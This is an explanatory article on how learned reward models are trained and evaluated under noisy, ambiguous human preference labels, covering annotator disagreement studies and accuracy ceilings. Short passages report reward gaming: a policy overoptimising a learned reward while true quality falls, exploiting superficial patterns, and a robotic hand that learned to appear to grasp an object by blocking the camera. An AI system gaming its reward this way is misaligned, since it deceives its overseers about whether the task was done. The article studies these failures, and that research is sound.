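# Evaluating Learned Reward Models When Human Preferences Are Noisy and Ambiguous

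## Reward models, preference labels and the two ways to test them

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to behaviour, such as an answer to a question or a robot's movement. Developers fit it to human judgments, usually records of which of two responses a person preferred, and then train an AI system to score highly on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, though few could write a formula for helpfulness.

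*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method in its present form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, which took them three to five seconds on average. One neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and another, the policy, learned to act in ways that earned that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, where the policy is the language model that writes the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

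### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." Answer B gives the same times in three paragraphs, with advice on egg size, altitude and cooling. An annotator (a person hired to compare responses) reads both and picks A. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to provide preference labels by ranking four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced far more comparisons than they would have with one pair per prompt.

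A label holds a choice and no number. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden positive strength p for each item and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A). The result is:

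P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If the reward model scores the short egg answer at 2 and the long one at 1, it predicts that annotators will choose the short one about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

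A reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

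Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. For each comparison the loss is:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))]

This is logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.31 when the labelled winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. A confident miss, with the winner's reward 3 lower, gives a loss of 3.05, about sixty times the loss when it is 3 higher. A single wrong label on an easy pair can therefore have a large effect on the fit.

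### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to the egg question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n selection still changes what users see, and researchers measure the change by KL divergence. This is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its probability under the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n throughout. By this measure, best-of-n stays close to the starting policy even when n is very large. The divergence is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with 16 samples, 5.9 with 1,000, and only about 10 with 60,000.

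Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable, over many thousands of rounds. The quantity that training pushes up is usually the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)]

In this expression, x is the question, y is the answer, π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the policy at the start of training, and β is a number the developers choose. If training has made an answer 7.4 times as probable, the logarithm is 2, and with β at 0.1 the answer's score drops by 0.2. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

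A practical reason to restrain the policy is that most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues collected came from its early versions, so the reward model had little chance to learn about answers unlike those. They added the penalty to guard against overoptimisation, which is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising.

### Learned and checkable rewards in 2026

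For much of mathematics and programming, developers do not need a learned reward model. A program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning stage used only prompts that could be checked automatically, so its developers did not need to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

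Chat, advice and creative writing allow no such check, and developers still use learned rewards for them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training an NVIDIA model across 21 environments with checkable rewards, then in a separate RLHF stage. The developers used a generative reward model, a language model that produces its assessment as text, in both stages. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar split, with a verifier for each checkable task and, for the rest, a generative reward model that compares every response with a fixed reference. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining fixed rules with both generative reward models and ordinary scoring ones. Its developers report that a policy has more difficulty raising its score through superficial patterns when the reward model is generative, but that the signals are less steady.

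Other work tries to use one tool for both domains. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a single reward model scored both mathematics and chat prompts, and the policy kept its gains in mathematics while adding most of the available gains in open-ended tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which developers break the quality of an open-ended answer into explicit criteria and have a language model judge the answer on each one.

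The distinction between the two families is less clear than the word "verifiable" suggests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checkers for mathematics typically ignore intermediate steps and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. Generative reward models can still depend on human labels; NVIDIA trained the one for Nemotron 3 Super on collections of human preferences.

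### Direct and indirect evaluation

Testing a reward model requires a standard of correctness. In the usual theory, that standard is a true reward, an unobserved function that expresses what people want, but its existence is disputed. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) assume that a single human has such a function, but note that their formal account departs from reality in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

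Direct evaluation tests the reward model's scores on comparisons held out from training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model scores the labelled winner higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it more strictly, as the share of pairs that the learned reward and the true reward put in the same order. Nobody can observe the true reward, so the human label stands in for it, and labels that are partly random limit any model's expected accuracy. Accuracy requires only labels, which Shang and colleagues give as a main reason it has become the standard measure. A tester can also check calibration, which is whether answers with a predicted 73% chance of winning win about 73% of the time.

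Indirect evaluation tests a policy trained on a reward model's scores. People, or a stronger model, judge the policy's answers. To compare two reward models, the tester trains a policy on each and compares the policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) did this with models of 4 billion parameters. Among reward models that gave a verdict without written reasoning, one trained for the task produced a policy that peaked at 961 on the study's Elo scale, while the policy from an off-the-shelf one peaked at 476. The results also depend on the starting policy and the training method, so a poor result has several possible causes.

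Ouyang and colleagues report both kinds of test. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Pairwise accuracy was 72.4% on labellers from the training groups and 69.6% on the held-out group. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the indirect test, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Reward model accuracy and these preference rates measure different things, so one can't be calculated from the other.

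Human judgment is expensive, so researchers often simulate it when studying finer questions. They treat the scores of a large reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth and use it to label the data from which other reward models learn. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons for learners with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learners with 0.6 to 4 billion. A gold model lets an experimenter look up the "true" reward of any answer at any time, which is impossible with people.

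### Three things called noise

Researchers use the word "noise" for several kinds of trouble with preference labels, and the remedies differ.

Label noise, in the strict sense, is a label that departs from the annotator's preference, as when someone at the end of a long shift prefers the short egg answer but clicks on the long one. Casper and colleagues attribute such mistakes to limited time, attention or care, and note that pay per example rewards people for cutting corners. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, errors should be very rare when one answer is far better than the other, but a tired annotator gets easy pairs wrong too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers still pick the better clip, so the predicted probability stays between 5% and 95%. If slips are independent, they tend to cancel out when several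 people label the same pair, but shared misconceptions would not.

Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. A cook in a hurry prefers the short answer, a beginner prefers the long one, and both would choose the same way if asked again. A single score for each answer can't represent this split. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same 73% for one person who picks A 73 times out of 100 as for a crowd in which 73 people always pick A and 27 never do. Both cases count as non-deterministic preferences, but the reward model favours some people's preferences over others' only in the second case. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward model accuracy dropped from 72.4% to 69.6% on unfamiliar labellers. This may be a small effect of such differences between people, although their contractors came through the same vendors and are a poor guide to how much the wider public would differ.

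A reward signal is ambiguous when several reward functions explain the data equally well. Suppose that labelers make no mistakes and all agree, and that in every pair the winning answer is both the shorter one and the one that gives the boiling time in its first sentence. A reward for brevity and a reward for getting to the point would both fit these labels perfectly, and their accuracy on further pairs of the same kind would be identical. The two rewards diverge when the policy produces something new, such as the one-word answer "Ten".

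Casper and colleagues describe a case, from work by Krakovna and colleagues, in which annotators trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping the object. The labels were consistent with both "grasp the object" and "appear to grasp the object". More labels from the same viewpoint would also have been consistent with both, but labels from a second camera angle might have distinguished the two.

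## What repeated human judgments show about preference labels

### How often annotators agree

The 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers dates from 2022, early in the method's history. It is also less impressive than it looks, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If each answer were equally likely to win and ties were impossible, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

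Agreement is modest in newer datasets too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, published the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been released only in merged form. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs of responses, either declaring a tie or marking one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses as that person's preference.

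The reported weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weighting penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so opposite strong preferences count for far more than a slight preference against a tie. For MultiPref, the total penalty was 73% of what random matching of the labels would produce.

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging when annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The most serious disagreements, in which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%). The original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement, so developers who used it saw less disagreement than the annotators had expressed.

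### Why annotators choose differently

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence in four classes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, with an intercoder kappa of just under 0.6. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
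| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
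| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. A HelpSteer2 user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described the server in the first person and the other printed a command prompt, which are both fair readings of the request.

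From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear prompt plays a part in over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements are not annotator errors. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. The coders inferred the reasons for disagreement from the material, without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder can find a sensible reason for disagreement even when an annotator clicked on the wrong answer. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. No category covers annotators' own slips, so the coding could not have measured how common they are.

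Ordinary reward models are poor at distinguishing response pairs that annotators disagree on from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained several on these labels, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. A model trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

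Training on every individual label made the models less confident about everything. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model's average probability for the response it favoured fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. A model that predicts a spread of rewards for each response helped more. It was 16 percentage points more likely than standard models to rank a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one.

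### Asking the same person again

If someone picked the short egg answer because they prefer brevity, they should pick it again next week. Testing this requires repeated questions, which most preference datasets don't include. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used two datasets in which the same person judged identical or similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

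A small language model turned each prompt into a vector, and prompts with close vectors were paired. A pair counted as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Neither percentage measures instability alone. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses, and different responses can deserve different scores. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool and find 54.9% of pairs inconsistent. The share is almost the same for loosely related prompts (54.0%) as for identical ones (54.8%). If it reflected only instability, it should fall as the items become more alike. The PluriHarms figure includes four prompt pairs that the researchers expected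 careful annotators to score differently, such as two requests for stories about cruelty to a cat, one much more graphic than the other.

In 44 PRISM cases, the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 281 judgments of these pairs, the scores differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

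In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to one wording of a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators as a group may not have agreed, since their averages for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7. One version mentions maximising power output, which may sound more like a legitimate aim. A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence that individuals score inconsistently. The averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of annotators changed their scores by more than 30 points. These changes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the averages.

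All of this concerns ratings, but reward models learn mostly from comparisons. Someone who scores generously on Monday and harshly on Friday could still choose the same winner on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than the survey tasks that have produced unstable answers. People also sometimes choose A over B yet rate B higher, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971.

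### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artifacts

Ghafouri and colleagues used ideas from survey research to sort the 44 repeated PRISM ratings into four kinds. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that had little relation to each other. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Such a response is called a non-attitude, and they classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) this way. One annotator scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

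Another 14 cases (32%) were constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. One person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer may have seemed balanced the one time and evasive the other. Four cases (9%) were measurement artifacts, where the annotator seems to have been confused or inattentive. For example, one annotator gave a response that merely repeated the prompt a 47 one time and a 1 another. The last case was a genuine preference that had not settled, with scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection.

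Each kind calls for a different response. Developers would discard a non-attitude, improve the question behind a constructed preference, repair the interface or screen annotators for an artifact, and train on a genuine preference. Some instability is harmless. A person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable. They are more worried about choices that change with wording or presentation order, because a reward model could learn to reward those features.

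The proportions are less trustworthy than the categories. Part of the test for a non-attitude was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. A bored annotator moving the slider carelessly would produce the same ratings as one with no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. They respond to concerns about inattention by noting that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. This makes inattention a less likely explanation, though someone can pass a check and still rush through rating a "Hello". Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, 57% is not an estimate of the share of all PRISM labels that are non-attitudes.

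### Leaving out inconsistent annotators

*Position* also contains a more alarming claim. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. For this analysis they measured inconsistency in another way. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For every annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they then calculated:

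inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A value near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings of unrelated prompts. But the prompts within a theme differ, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will have a high score, while one who rates everything on the theme 100 will have a score of 0.

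The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that, or 6.6 points, if both halves carry equal weight. The correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. Part of the correlation may arise because the scale stops at 100, so a person who finds most of a theme extremely harmful has little room to vary.

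To count flipped verdicts, they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels from the whole group, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. They do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. Since both restrictions reversed some verdicts, some prompts were probably so close to the threshold that any change of panel might reverse the result.

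Filtering also changes whose views count. Here it would keep the stricter half of the annotators, and the data don't establish that they are right. It would not remove an obvious social group, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. In their position paper, Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also limit their argument, since they expect most people's preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better than the other.

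### Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

Even a person with settled views has to turn them into a choice. For clips of behaviour such as those Christiano and colleagues used, the usual assumption is that people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared this with a rule based on regret. By regret they mean how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. This "clip regret" is distinct from the regret of a trained policy, which is the true reward lost by optimising a learned reward. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

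clip regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the most reward still obtainable from a given position. In a delivery game that Knox and colleagues designed, a van loses 1 point per move on ordinary road and earns 50 on reaching its destination. Suppose the van starts ten moves away. V is then 41, from nine moves at −1 and a final move worth 50. One clip shows three moves towards the destination and another shows three moves away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −3, so the summed-reward rule predicts an even split between them. The van that moved closer can still collect 44, so its clip regret is 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0. The van that moved away can collect only 38, so its clip regret is 6. Given this difference of 6, the logistic formula predicts that people will choose the clip of the van moving closer 99.8% of the time.

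To see which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught the game to online workers and collected their choices on one map. They removed data from people who failed a comprehension test or preferred to crash into a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for clip regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret rule typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Regret describes the choices better, but a large part of them remains unexplained.

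The difference mattered in practice only when data were scarce. With about 180 choices or more, rewards learned under either rule led to near-optimal driving, but with 18 to 90 choices, those learned under the regret rule did so more often. Knox and colleagues had also gathered a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward rule, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

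A further test used 100 randomly generated versions of the game, with a program instead of people labelling clips according to each rule. A learner that assumed the same rule then tried to recover the reward. The regret rule produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without random variation in the labels. A learner would therefore learn more from people's choices if they were based on regret, but only the study with human choices bears on whether they are.

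### Changing the rule that people follow

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards choosing by summed reward or by regret, without changing the game's rewards. In one experiment, participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen as they chose. In another, they learned to work out one of these quantities themselves. A third experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The version meant to encourage summed reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

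The table compares each changed condition with its control. Accuracy is the share of choices that matched the target rule's ranking of the clips, and the final column describes the performance of a reward learned from those choices.

| Change | Target rule | People (changed / control) | Prediction loss | Accuracy | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Lower (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) | Better |
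| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Lower (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Lower (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Lower (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Lower (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | About equal | About equal | Better |
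| Wording | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Lower (p < 0.05) | Higher (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Lower, not significant | Higher, not significant | Better |
| Wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Lower, not significant | Higher, not significant | Better |
| Wording, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Lower, not significant | Lower | Mixed |

Showing participants regret or summed reward, or teaching them about it, clearly changed their choices within the same game. Training in regret no longer changed their choices when they moved to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired, since regret is laborious to calculate. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret rule better than trained people's choices fitted the summed-reward rule.

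Wording had smaller and less predictable effects. In the game with chance, tunnels moved the van to random places, so a good decision could end badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people weigh the reward in a clip together with where the van ended up (change in expected return in the table), but it shifted their choices significantly towards regret. Each wording condition had nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compare individual labels. Since each person supplied many labels, the p-values probably overstate how certain the effects are.

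One row of the table is an exception to the general pattern. People trained to choose by summed reward followed that rule more closely, but the reward learned from their choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule, because choices based on summed reward can leave important features of the reward undetermined. Labels that better match a learner's assumptions therefore don't guarantee a better reward.

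The choice between these rules has had little effect on chatbots so far, because developers usually treat a whole response as a single step. It should matter more for systems that learn from long conversations or tasks, where a labeller may see only part of what happens.

### What labellers believe about the agent

Clip regret compares each action with perfect play from that point on, which labellers may not expect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge an action by what they think the agent will manage to do next. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a labeller who assumes perfect driving will choose it. If the trained car steers less precisely, that label will have trained it to drive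 where small mistakes are fatal.

Their model keeps the logistic formula but replaces the perfect policy with the policy the labeller imagines. In a simplified version of the cliff problem, a safe action earns nothing and a risky action leads to a point where the agent can win or lose. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent would lose less than half the time. So two labellers with the same values could give opposite labels because one has more confidence in the agent.

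Dandekar and colleagues found that priming human participants with different ideas of the agent's abilities caused a statistically significant change in their preferences. In separate simulations with artificial labels, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies than a more realistic belief did. In their account, the ideal labeller would make the choices that lead to the best policy achievable by training on those particular comparisons. This would require knowing how the learning algorithm will respond to the labels. They offer the ideal as a theoretical reference point and don't suggest that anyone could calculate it in practice.

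If this account is correct, a label can become wrong even though the labeller's values haven't changed. For example, "take the safe road" is good advice for a clumsy driver but becomes needlessly cautious once the driver has had more training.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Checking annotators for consistency is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Combining repeats with several annotators per item would also help distinguish individual uncertainty from disagreement between people, which vote shares alone cannot do. Repeats would show how much randomness a test set contains before anyone uses it to measure a reward model's accuracy.

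Asking an annotator to judge the same comparison again cannot reveal a misunderstanding that stays the same each time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could give identical answers every time, although they are answering different questions. Asking annotators how they read the instructions would be more likely to reveal the problem.

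Consistent judgments can still be incorrect. One of the disputed HelpSteer2 prompts asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. If every annotator had preferred that response, and preferred it again a month later, the labels would have been perfectly reliable despite favoring a wrong answer.

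## How noisy labels and ties distort accuracy on a held-out test

### The highest accuracy that random labels allow

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the short egg answer to the long one, and the test set records the choice of one annotator picked at random. A reward model that scores the short answer higher will match this label 60% of the time, and one that scores the long answer higher will match it 40% of the time. No reward model can do better than 60% on this pair.

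More generally, let p be the chance that an annotator prefers answer A. The best possible chance of matching the label is the larger of p and 1 − p. Averaging this over the test pairs gives the accuracy ceiling:

accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

Statisticians usually work with the lowest possible error, called the Bayes error, which is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all items. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that the same average over a random sample of items is an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error when the tester knows p for each sampled item.

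If p is 0.9 for half of the pairs in a test set and 0.6 for the other half, the accuracy ceiling with one label per pair is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 75%. Even a reward model that favours the more popular answer in every pair would appear to be wrong a quarter of the time.

The ceiling rises if the tester collects three labels per pair and keeps the majority choice. The majority prefers A when all three or exactly two annotators do, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 97.2% when p is 0.9 and 64.8% when p is 0.6, so the ceiling is 81%. With five labels per pair, it would be 83.7%. Going from one label per pair to five would therefore raise the same reward model's accuracy on the same answers by almost 9 points. For this reason, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) treats tests against single labels, majority votes and full label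 distributions as separate problems.

### Why annotator agreement is not the ceiling

Inoshita cites simulations by Richie and colleagues (2022) that contradict the hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) had stated that hypothesis.

In the example above, two annotators agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 0.9 and 52% when p is 0.6. Average agreement is 67%, which is 8 points below the ceiling. A reward model can exceed this rate because it can always choose the more popular answer, whereas an individual annotator sometimes holds the minority view.

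Agreement does limit where the ceiling can be. Write d for the gap between the two vote shares, so that a 90–10 split has a d of 0.8. Then:

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

accuracy ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is never below the agreement rate. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which is compatible with any ceiling from 72.6% to 83.6%. The ceiling is 72.6% if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and 83.6% if every pair has the same 84–16 split. Their reward models' accuracy of 72.4% could therefore be almost at the ceiling or about 11 points below it, assuming that both figures describe similar pairs.

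### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate it from several labels on the same pair. Putting the observed vote shares straight into the formula tends to overestimate the ceiling, because small panels usually look more united than the population they come from. With one label per pair, every vote is unanimous and the estimated ceiling is always 100%.

With three labels, the larger vote share still overestimates the accuracy ceiling. When p is 0.6, three annotators are unanimous 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the larger vote share averages 76%. When p is 0.9, it averages 91%. The estimated ceiling for the example is then 83.5%, compared with a true ceiling of 75% for single labels. A tester would wrongly conclude that a perfect reward model could still gain 8.5 percentage points.

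Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that, on average, this method never overestimates the lowest possible error. They also show that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for items with a clear majority, where m is the number of labels per item, but can shrink as slowly as 1/√m for nearly even splits. They calculate that the bias for an image dataset with about 50 labels per item was at most 0.28 percentage points, whereas an earlier bound allowed almost 56.

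Few preference datasets have 50 labels per pair. Inoshita examined a more typical case, a collection of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated lowest possible error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method. Point estimates of the share of one classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, where a figure above 100% would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. The only claim that held under every method was that this share was at least about 33%. Preference tests usually have two options, which makes p easier to estimate, but an accuracy ceiling based on three labels per pair still needs a wide margin of error.

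### Labels flipped at random

The ceiling takes people's choices as the target. A tester may instead believe that every pair has a better answer and that annotators sometimes record the wrong one. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the pair, and that a reward model truly picks the better answer with probability a. The model matches the label in two cases. Either it is right and the label is right, which has probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. Adding these gives:

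observed accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75%, one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 70%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65%. The 90% model still scores higher than the 80% model, but by 5 points instead of 10.

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. With 1,000 test pairs, and treating the two models' results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points when the labels are correct and 2.1 points when a quarter are wrong. The gap therefore falls from about 6.3 standard errors to 2.4, and the tester would need 7,000 pairs to bring it back to 6.3. Testing both models on the same pairs gives more precision, because only the pairs on which they differ matter. If the stronger model is right on every pair that the weaker one gets right, the gap is 10.5 standard errors with correct labels and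 5.1 with noisy ones.

A tester who knows e can reverse the formula:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

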